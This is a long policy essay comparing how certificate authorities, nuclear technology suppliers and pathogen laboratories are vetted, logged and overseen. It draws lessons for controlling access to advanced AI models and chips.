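After Google found the false google.com certificate, Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the sites' owners. Google's engineers found more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec looked again and admitted to another 164, plus 2,458 for web addresses that nobody had registered. Sleevi (2015) announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Symantec would have to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

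That requirement led Ayer to find 108 suspicious certificates, starting from the ones for example.com. He reported them on Mozilla's public mailing list in January 2017. Many listed an organisation called "test". Symantec had let four outside companies check applicants on its behalf, and one of them, CrossCert in South Korea, had not checked properly. Symantec relied on audits to supervise these partners, but it did not notice that CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money. Another partner had used an unlicensed auditor until 2016.

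Google and Mozilla investigated in public. Mozilla published a list of accusations with Symantec's reply to each, and struck out two for lack of evidence. It also admitted that it had not objected when it received Symantec's own poor audit results. In March 2017, Google said that at least 30,000 certificates had been wrongly issued. Symantec said the number was 127 and that no consumer had been harmed. According to Mozilla's file, investigators confirmed 127 cases, but Symantec's partners had issued more than 30,000 certificates in all, which helps to explain the gap. Most of those certificates were not known to be false, but the partners' records were too poor for anyone to rely on the certificates.

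Symantec was too big for browsers to remove at once. It had issued over 30% of valid certificates in early 2015, and a sudden ban would have broken many honest sites and taught users to ignore warnings. Some site owners needed Symantec because older devices recognised few other authorities. One critic in the public discussion said that Google was punishing innocent customers, and that he had lost a cheap supplier he could not replace in an earlier removal.

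The final plan gave customers more time. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) required an independent company to take over issuing Symantec's certificates by December 2017. Symantec chose a competitor, DigiCert, and sold it the whole certificate business. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when full logging began. That October, 19 months after Google's first proposal, it stopped accepting all other certificates from Symantec's old system. Site owners could get replacements from DigiCert or any other trusted authority. The industry's rule-making group also banned authorities from letting outsiders check who controls a web address.

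### Entrust

Google stopped trusting Entrust as a certificate authority in 2024, saying that it kept breaking rules and was slow to put things right. Google did not accuse it of letting an impostor through. In one incident, Entrust should have cancelled 26,668 faulty certificates within five days, but by 1 May 2024 it had cancelled about 55% of them, according to Mozilla. Entrust blamed its customers' circumstances and confusion about a rule change. An authority has a commercial reason to delay, because the site owners who pay it dislike replacing certificates in a hurry, while visitors bear the risk of a bad one.

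Mozilla demanded a plan with measurable targets and reminded Entrust that it had given similar guarantees in 2020. Google acted first, in June. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of failures and broken promises, and applied Google's own policy, which requires an authority's value to Chrome's users to exceed the risk of keeping it. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) replied that the company had misread the rules and, in trying to fix this, had made further errors unrelated to security. Another critic of Entrust, in *Mozilla Entrust issues*, had thought that its record was less serious than those that led to earlier removals and that browser makers had milder options.

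Entrust's customers had an easier time than Symantec's. Chrome rejected only certificates issued after 11 November 2024, and Mozilla only those issued after 30 November, according to PPC Land's *Chrome and Mozilla to distrust Entrust TLS certificates in late 2024*. Site owners could keep their existing certificates until they expired and then switch to another authority. SSLMate's *Entrust distrust more disruptive than intended* calculated that the last certificate Firefox accepted would expire by 2 January 2026, since a certificate could last at most 398 days. Chrome's cut-off was harder to evade because it used the timestamps from the logs instead of the date on the certificate, which an authority can falsify.

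### The power of the browser makers

Certificate authorities are still gatekeepers, but anyone can now look up the certificates they issue in public logs, and browser makers can replace an authority that behaves badly. If no other company could have issued certificates, browser makers would have had to keep trusting Symantec even after the logs exposed its bad behavior. Larger authorities are also harder to replace, which may be why DigiNotar lost browsers' trust within days while Symantec kept some of it for more than a year.

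A few browser makers hold the power to remove authorities, so they are custodians too. *Entrust situation*, a DigiCert presentation by Rowley and Trzupek, put Chrome's share of the market at about 65% in 2024. A website that Chrome rejects loses most of its visitors, whatever other browsers do. Mozilla had wanted to reject Symantec's older certificates in late 2017, but after Google settled on April 2018, Mozilla planned to reject them in May 2018. In the discussion *Distrust of Entrust by Google*, one commenter wrote that Google held "the keys to the web" and could block an authority almost overnight.

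Google also had its own interests. It was setting up a certificate authority when it moved against Symantec, and a commenter in sahsanu's thread *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* asked, half-jokingly, whether the two were connected. Another replied that Symantec's rule-breaking was the more likely reason, and the public evidence supports that. But Google's plan exempted a few independently run and audited authorities that operated under Symantec's name, and according to Mozilla's file, the only customers left in Symantec's programme for such authorities were Google and Apple. Google was therefore probably exempting itself, although the audits were a good reason for the exemption.

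Public argument is the main restraint on this power. No outside body can remove a browser maker the way browser makers remove certificate authorities. Google published its evidence, answered objections and softened its first plan, but it did so by choice and said it could not promise the same process in an emergency. It also noted that Microsoft and Apple did not announce such changes before making them. Companies can override Chrome's decision on their own networks, and users can switch browsers, but website owners can't make their visitors switch.

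### Could AI developers log their approvals?

Laurie noted that the same kind of log could hold any data, as long as there are criteria for what goes into it. An AI developer could therefore log each user it approves for a restricted model, with the date, the level of access and the stated purpose. A company could discover that an impostor had gained access in its name, and rivals could see whether the developer favoured its investors. The developer could not change the record unnoticed after an attack.

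Making the log complete would be the hard part. Every visitor's browser receives a site's certificate and can reject one that is missing from the logs. An AI approval passes only between the developer and the customer, so a developer could serve an unlogged customer without anyone noticing. A separate cloud company that runs the model could prevent this by refusing requests from accounts not in the log, but some developers own their data centres. The log would also have to include rejected applications.

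Publishing the names of approved users would be riskier than publishing the names of websites, which are mostly public already. Thieves could use the list to choose which accounts to steal, and it might show which hospitals or power companies were still looking for flaws in their systems. Some AI developers already keep their partner lists secret. They could publish a sealed entry for each approval, made by taking a fingerprint of the user's details mixed with a long random number so that nobody could guess the name. Outsiders could count the approvals and check that none had changed, and an inspector with the original details could examine who was behind them. But the public would have to trust the inspector, and a wronged company could not find its own name in the log.

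Even a complete log would not make AI developers as replaceable as certificate authorities. One authority's certificate works about as well as another's, so Entrust's customers lost little by leaving. If only one developer has a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, its customers cannot switch to another, and a regulator that shuts off access harms both them and the developer.

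## Nuclear technology supplied to trusted states

A country that has sold a nuclear reactor cannot cut off an untrustworthy buyer the way a browser maker can drop a certificate authority with an update. The reactor may run for decades and outlast the government that bought it. Nuclear technology is still the standard example of successful gatekeeping, because only nine states have nuclear weapons some 80 years after the United States built the first ones.

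### The plan for international ownership

In early 1946, the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, for a policy on the international control of atomic energy. Acheson turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power utility. The board included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The board wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

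*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as reproduced by Atomic Archive, proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It rejected the simplest policy, which was to let each country run its own reactors, forbid it to make bombs, and send inspectors. A reactor produces plutonium whether its owner wants electricity or weapons, and the report concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security against diversion while rival nations owned the plants. Under the agency, inspectors would not have to work out what a mine or reactor was for, because anyone else opening one would be warning enough.

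The consultants also wanted the agency to do research, because a body that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated bomb-grade uranium were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true of such plants, but warned that it was "not a law of nature".

They also planned for the possibility that the agency would fail. The agency would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no large lead and would alert everyone else.

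President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. Time's *The Inflexibles* pointed out that a state willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse the punishment too.

The more serious dispute was about who would make the first concession. The United States would reduce its arsenal only as each stage of international control took effect, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before it would negotiate, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Each government was asking the other to trust it during the most dangerous period. On 31 December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council, according to the Wilson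 Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Baruch had made things worse by giving the Soviet delegate three days to agree, but a more patient negotiator would probably have failed too, because the Soviet Union was already rushing to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

### Reactors in exchange for promises

President Eisenhower proposed a different approach in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied other countries with reactors, fuel and training. In return, they promised not to use this help for weapons and, in most cases, accepted inspection. This was close to the policy the consultants had rejected in 1946, but the American monopoly had ended by then, and a country that could not buy a reactor from the United States might get one from the Soviet Union. The International Atomic Energy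 Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was responsible for both promoting nuclear energy and checking that nobody diverted it to weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, turned the bargain into a general rule. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

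The treaty therefore has two sets of custodians. Inspectors check the states that have promised not to build weapons, but the treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to admit them.

### How inspectors account for material

Safeguards combine bookkeeping with seals, cameras and inspections. The bookkeeping resembles the reconciliation that regulators want from banks. For each plant, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

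MUF = (B + I − O) − E

B is the amount at the start of the period, I is the amount the plant received or produced, O is the amount it shipped out, and E is the amount inspectors measure at the end. If a plant starts with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 150 kg and ends with 245 kg, then 5 kg is missing. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

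The IAEA compares such losses with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs.

This works well at most power reactors, where the fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count and seal, but much less well at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. Suppose such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements have a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. An inspector who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm will have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if the thief takes at least 3.3 standard errors, or about 263 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities. Inspectors make up for this with cameras and more frequent measurements, but the consultants' pessimism in 1946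 was partly justified for plants of this kind.

Safeguards also cannot stop a government from diverting its own nuclear material to weapons. They are meant to detect the diversion early enough for other governments to react, so the most dangerous material needs the most frequent checks.

### Iran before and after the revolution

In 1967, under Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied the Shah of Iran, an ally, with a small research reactor in Tehran. According to NTI's *Tehran Research Reactor (TRR)*, it came with 5.58 kg of highly enriched uranium and shielded rooms for producing medical isotopes. The fuel was less than a quarter of a "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount of material at which a bomb can't be ruled out. NTI estimates that the reactor could produce up to 600 grams of plutonium a year, so it would have needed more than 13 years to make 8 kg, the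 significant quantity for plutonium. The sale was cautious by these measures, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards.

The Shah's later plans for large power stations worried American officials much more. In 1974, Defense Department officials said the stations could provide material for hundreds of weapons. State Department officials warned that "an aggressive successor to the Shah" might want the bomb to complete Iran's military dominance of the region. *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, records that such fears led the Ford administration to seek special controls on any material it supplied. The Shah's government resisted, and its atomic energy chief said in 1977 that no country had the right to dictate nuclear policy to another. The National Security Archive compares this claim with those of the Islamic Republic.

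American officials thus foresaw the trusted-custodian problem five years before the 1979 revolution. They also thought India's nuclear test was probably giving the Shah himself second thoughts about renouncing nuclear weapons, according to a mid-1970s assessment quoted by the Azerbaijani news agency Trend.

After the revolution, the United States stopped supplying fuel but could not take back the reactor. Argentina agreed in 1987 to provide a new core, according to PBS's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2010). The new fuel was less enriched and under safeguards, but between 1988 and 1992 Iran conducted secret reprocessing experiments on material it had irradiated in the reactor. When the Argentine fuel was running out, Iran tried to arrange a fuel exchange with Russia and France. The deal collapsed, and Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 20% itself to keep the reactor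 running.

The American reactor gave Iran experience and, four decades later, a public reason to enrich uranium. The means to enrich it came largely from a leak in the Netherlands, not from the reactor.

### India's test

Canada supplied India's CIRUS reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised in 1956 to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for inspections. The reactor started up in 1960. India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with that plutonium under the Rajasthan desert.

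The Indian government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise. The claim had some basis, because the United States had spent years studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and harbours. But Canada had told India in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a breach. Canadian officials had also worried that a reactor supplied to India would become a "Do-It-Yourself Bomb Kit", according to a headline in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations*. Canada was relying on the word "peaceful", which the two governments had never agreed how to define.

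India was still a democracy governed by the same party, so a supplier that watched only for coups or hostile elections would have missed how its circumstances had changed before the test. It had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb in 1964. Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister who made the promise, had died, and his daughter, Indira Gandhi, approved the test.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but CIRUS kept running until 2010. Changing the rules for future buyers was more useful. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for sales, and a 1978 US law generally required recipients without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants, not just the imported ones. By 2008 the gatekeepers' aims had changed as well, and the group exempted India from that requirement at the urging of the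 United States, which wanted closer ties with India.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, went to work in 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm. The firm was a contractor to Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium with centrifuges. A centrifuge is a tall, thin cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. The three governments relied on security clearances and restricted areas to protect the designs, but Khan's employer gave him secret documents to translate, and he spent time in the plant.

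After India's test, Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister. Dutch officials grew suspicious, and his employer moved him to less sensitive work. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and an equally useful list of the companies that made the parts. Many of those companies sold to him, often legally, because export rules covered complete centrifuges better than their components. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but a higher court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Pakistan tested its first bombs in 1998.

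Khan then became a supplier himself. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a bomb design. In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later and handed over its documents. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. Pakistan's government said he had acted without its approval, which many outside experts doubt.

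Iran's first centrifuges used designs from this network. A single employee of a contractor therefore did more to weaken nuclear controls than the sale of a reactor to the Shah did. Material accounting would not have caught him, because he took no uranium. The consultants' warning about Oak Ridge also proved correct with centrifuges. They use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion, the older method, needs for the same amount of enrichment, so a government can hide them in a factory or under a mountain.

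### How much the controls achieved

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Kennedy was trying to win support for a ban on nuclear tests, so his figure may be a poor guide to what would have happened without controls. But many countries did begin pursuing nuclear weapons and then stop, including Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Argentina. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

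South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then dismantling them around 1990, shortly before white rule ended. Its government said it did this because the region was becoming more secure, but some historians suspect that it also did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit them. If so, this is a rare case of a custodian destroying a dangerous technology partly because it did not trust its successor.

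Researchers disagree about why there are so few nuclear states. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. On this evidence, Atoms for Peace partly defeated its own purpose. Nicholas Miller replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power are more likely to be caught seeking weapons and have more to lose from sanctions. Fuhrmann studied peaceful nuclear help, while Miller studied nuclear power programmes, and a country can receive training or a research reactor without depending on foreign fuel for its electricity.

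R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues from the history of centrifuge programmes that most countries could build basic centrifuges with little or no foreign help. If he is right, export controls cannot be the main reason so few countries have the bomb, and most governments must not want it enough. Many have had less reason to want it because the United States promised to defend them. However, the effect of alliances is hard to separate from that of controls. South Korea dropped its programme in the 1970s after the United States threatened to withdraw its support, so the control worked because of the alliance.

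The treaty's effect is hard to assess because countries with no interest in the bomb are the most willing to sign. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. The most plausible reading is that most potential nuclear states held back because of their alliances or because they did not want the bomb, while controls delayed the rest and gave other governments time to pressure them. According to the National Security Archive, Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State in the mid-1970s, thought the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable but wanted to slow it.

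### Iran and the treaty in 2026

In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment to 3.67% and accept stricter inspections in return for relief from sanctions. A change of leader again upset the bargain, this time in the United States, when President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018. Inspectors had found Iran to be complying with the deal's main limits. Iran then gradually abandoned those limits and began enriching to 60% in 2021.

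The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks later that month. The IAEA had estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Enriching uranium to 60% takes roughly 99% of the work needed to reach the 90% typical of weapons.

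Inspectors should check material like this every month, but they have not seen it since the bombing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). They also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the strikes began. Iran still lets inspectors into its Bushehr power station. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to work towards a weapon, but nobody can rule it out.

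The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In May, the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, partly because of a dispute over Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals had expired in February. On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed sanctions after the board did the same in 2006. Action is unlikely this time because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any Council action, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

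In November, Iran said it could not discuss renewed inspections while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Some Iranian officials suspect inspectors of spying. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) blames the attacks for growing calls to reconsider membership of the NPT. On 23 November, the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il reported that a committee chairman had said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently. In early December, the US naval blockade of Iran was still in place, and the speaker of parliament described the situation as "neither war nor peace", according to Global Times' *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026).

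Iran's complaint has some force, since a member gains little from the treaty if its inspected sites are bombed anyway. But Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors for years before anyone attacked it, and ordinary power stations don't need uranium enriched to 60%. The bombing destroyed equipment, but inspectors lost track of the most dangerous material as a result. Using war to enforce nuclear controls has done serious harm before. In 2003, the United States, the most powerful custodian, invaded Iraq partly on the claim that it had revived its nuclear programme. It ignored IAEA inspectors, who had reported finding no evidence of this and were right.

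### Why the gate held, and whether it would hold for AI

Nuclear controls have had three physical advantages. Bomb material is scarce, since only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235 and plutonium has to be made in reactors. For decades, the plants that produce this material were too large to hide easily. Inspectors can also measure stocks against a threshold that hardly changes, because the amount of material a bomb needs depends mostly on physics.

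Advanced AI chips have some of these advantages. Only a few companies can make them, and the machines they use are even harder to copy. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips uses enough electricity to be noticeable, and inspectors could count chips by serial number, much as they count fuel assemblies. Chips also go out of date within years, so a supplier that stops selling to a hostile government has leverage that the United States did not have with a reactor in Tehran.

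But smugglers can carry chips in ordinary luggage, and chips emit no radiation that detectors could pick up. A customer can also rent them from another country, so their location does not necessarily reveal who is using them. The threshold is the hardest part to copy, because a limit on computing power can soon miss capable models, whereas twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 is as dangerous now as it was in 1970. California's vetoed bill, for example, would probably have missed o1-mini.

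Software has none of the three advantages once someone has copied it, so an AI model's weights are more like Khan's blueprints than like uranium. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants recognised in 1946 that knowledge was part of the American monopoly and passing it on could speed up a rival's work. But even with Khan's designs, Pakistan needed years of purchasing, construction and testing to produce bomb material. Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as soon as they have enough computers. Export controls can therefore help keep a model from leaving the country, but they cannot impose the long delay that gave governments time to act against nuclear programmes.

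## Dangerous pathogens in vetted laboratories

Pathogens are harder to account for than uranium, which nuclear inspectors can weigh to notice when some is missing. Because pathogens multiply, inspectors can tell little from the amount in a freezer about whether anyone has taken some. Governments therefore put more effort into choosing who may handle them. Hardly anyone thinks the public should be able to order the Ebola virus, so the debate is less about whether to restrict access than about how many holders to approve and how closely to watch them.

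### Registration, vetting and inspection

From 1997, the United States required laboratories to register before sending or receiving certain dangerous pathogens, but they did not have to report pathogens they already had. When somebody mailed anthrax spores in 2001, the government had no complete list of the laboratories that held them. In 2002, Congress required laboratories to register if they possessed such pathogens, and the Federal Select Agent Program began the next year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it jointly. It covers pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease.

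A laboratory applies by listing the agents it wants, the work it plans, the rooms it will use and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the laboratory must normally renew at least every three years. The FBI checks each person's records every three years, and the law bars people such as fugitives, those with serious convictions and those who have been committed to a mental institution. The laboratory needs permission for each transfer and must report any theft, loss or release immediately.

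At the end of 2024, the programme had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. That year it carried out 196 inspections and revoked no registrations. It granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people, most often because they were in the country unlawfully. Laboratories reported nine losses, no thefts and 273 releases, a category that includes exposing a worker inside the building. None of the releases made anyone ill. The programme also reported that, since 2003, work with these agents in regulated laboratories had killed no laboratory workers and made nobody in the general public ill.

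This is a good record, but it depends largely on laboratories reporting their own accidents, and an inventory lists only what a laboratory knows it has. In July 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, probably from the 1950s. International agreement allowed only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, to keep the virus.

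The overseers have weaknesses too. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the Federal Select Agent Program's lack of independent oversight, according to The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens*. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture regulate their own laboratories. They also depend on Congress for money. The programme issued 197 final inspection reports in 2024, all within its target of 30 business days, and 164 in 2025, 88% of them within the target. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) mentioned a lapse in both agencies' funding in 2025, which may explain some of the drop.

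### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to media organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The Postal Service closed two sorting centres, one for more than two years and the other for almost three and a half.

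The FBI at first suspected Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Investigators cleared him after they traced the anthrax to a particular batch, because he had never had access to the rooms that held it. The government settled with him in 2008 for about $5.8 million.

The batch was in a flask that belonged to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the same laboratory. Ivins had earlier helped the FBI examine powder from one of the letters. Prosecutors cited his unusual hours in the laboratory before each mailing, and suggested that he acted because his life's work seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened. He died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial. The Justice Department closed it in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

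The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review its laboratory work. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed that the bureau had identified the strain correctly, but found the link to Ivins's flask weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, because some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch, a possibility the FBI had not explored rigorously. The committee concluded that science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. It did not review the detective work and took no view on anyone's guilt. The FBI replied, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches*, that it had solved the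 case through the whole investigation, not science alone.

Even if Ivins was innocent, the anthrax probably came from a legitimate laboratory. The strain came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. Laboratories around the world had received samples, and the culprit most likely worked in one of them or got the anthrax from someone who did.

The Army also missed warning signs about Ivins. Lawfare reported that a court-ordered panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, concluded that his decades of mental problems should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens. But the Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not require periodic rechecks until 2009, according to CBS News. He lost access to the anthrax strain only in November 2007, after the FBI raided his house. By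 then the Select Agent Program had been running for about four years. Its records check would have found a conviction or a commitment to an institution, but Ivins apparently had neither until his involuntary commitment in 2008.

### More laboratories and more insiders

After the attacks, the government paid for more research on vaccines and treatments, which required more laboratories. The number of US laboratories with the highest level of containment grew from five before the attacks to 15 by 2007, including at least one still being planned, according to the GAO. At the next level down, 1,362 laboratories had registered with the CDC in 2008, according to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*. The GAO found in 2009 that this expansion had at first lacked a government-wide strategy.

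Nobody kept a national list before 2002, so it is uncertain how many more people gained access. A congressional commission put the number of approved people at nearly 15,000 in 2008. If an insider sent the letters, the government's response gave many more people the same opportunity. The GAO noted that the FBI's allegation against Ivins had raised concerns about insider misuse of these laboratories.

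Having more insiders raises the chance that one will turn dangerous, but the new laboratories also produced work on vaccines and treatments, which would reduce the harm from an attack. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. The number of people with approval fell by about 40% between 2008 and 2024, to 8,902, and 105 organisations gave up their registrations between 2015 and 2024.

Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and to keep monitoring them afterwards. These checks might have caught Ivins, because they cover behaviour that leaves no official record. But they rely on people to report their colleagues, and they could backfire if a scientist avoids seeing a psychiatrist for fear of losing a job.

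### Live anthrax from Dugway

Holders can also cause harm by accident. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, supplied other laboratories with killed anthrax for research and testing detectors. In May 2015, the Defense Department disclosed that a private laboratory in Maryland had found live spores in one of these samples. A Pentagon review published in July found that Dugway had sent live spores to 86 laboratories in 20 states, Washington DC and seven foreign countries over about a decade. A later count, which included laboratories that had received the samples secondhand, reached 194. Roughly 30 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody fell ill.

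Dugway was a registered laboratory with vetted staff, but killed anthrax does not count as a select agent. Once Dugway's staff recorded a batch as dead, they could ship it without the programme's permission, and the recipient did not have to be registered or take special precautions. Whether the controls applied therefore depended on the staff's own judgement, which was often wrong. Of the 33 supposedly dead batches in Dugway's stock, 17 contained live spores.

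The Pentagon stopped the shipments, and an Army investigation criticised Dugway's leaders for complacency. In 2017, the Select Agent Program began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing agents and keep a certificate for each batch. The laboratory still decides whether the agent in a batch is dead, though an inspector can later use the certificate to check that decision.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

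Access to a pathogen is easier to restrict than access to knowledge about it. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers described forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely spread between people.

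The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The government passed this recommendation on to the journals. The board feared that somebody might use the details to cause a pandemic, and publication could not be undone. Opponents replied that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Some of the countries that had supplied virus samples might also stop sharing them if their scientists could not see the resulting research.

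The journals were willing to consider cutting details from the papers if the government could get the full versions to scientists who needed them, but no system existed for doing so. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists qualified and stop them from passing the papers on. In February 2012, a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. The advisory board met again in March, considered revised manuscripts and new information, and voted to support publishing both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by June.

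One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the US government had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. The government did have a conflict of interest, because the National Institutes of Health had funded both studies and ran the advisory board. But the revised papers had given members reasons to change their minds, and outsiders could not tell how much the choice of speakers mattered. The board could not enforce its advice, but the Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. He objected, but applied for the licence and received it.

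### Giving an outside body the key

In 2025, a different group of scientists published a sensitive paper while restricting its details. Many DNA-printing companies use software to check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that this software missed thousands of AI-generated designs. They told the software's developers privately and helped update it before publishing in *Science*. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to be dangerous.

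Other scientists needed the data to check these results and build better screening, but the same data could help someone evade the screening. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reported that the researchers and *Science* therefore withheld some of the material. They let an outside non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), decide who has a legitimate use for it.

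IBBIS, based in Geneva, has sorted the material into tiers by how dangerous it would be if misused. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and biosecurity experts review the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement not to pass the material on. IBBIS can also release information more widely when it is no longer dangerous.

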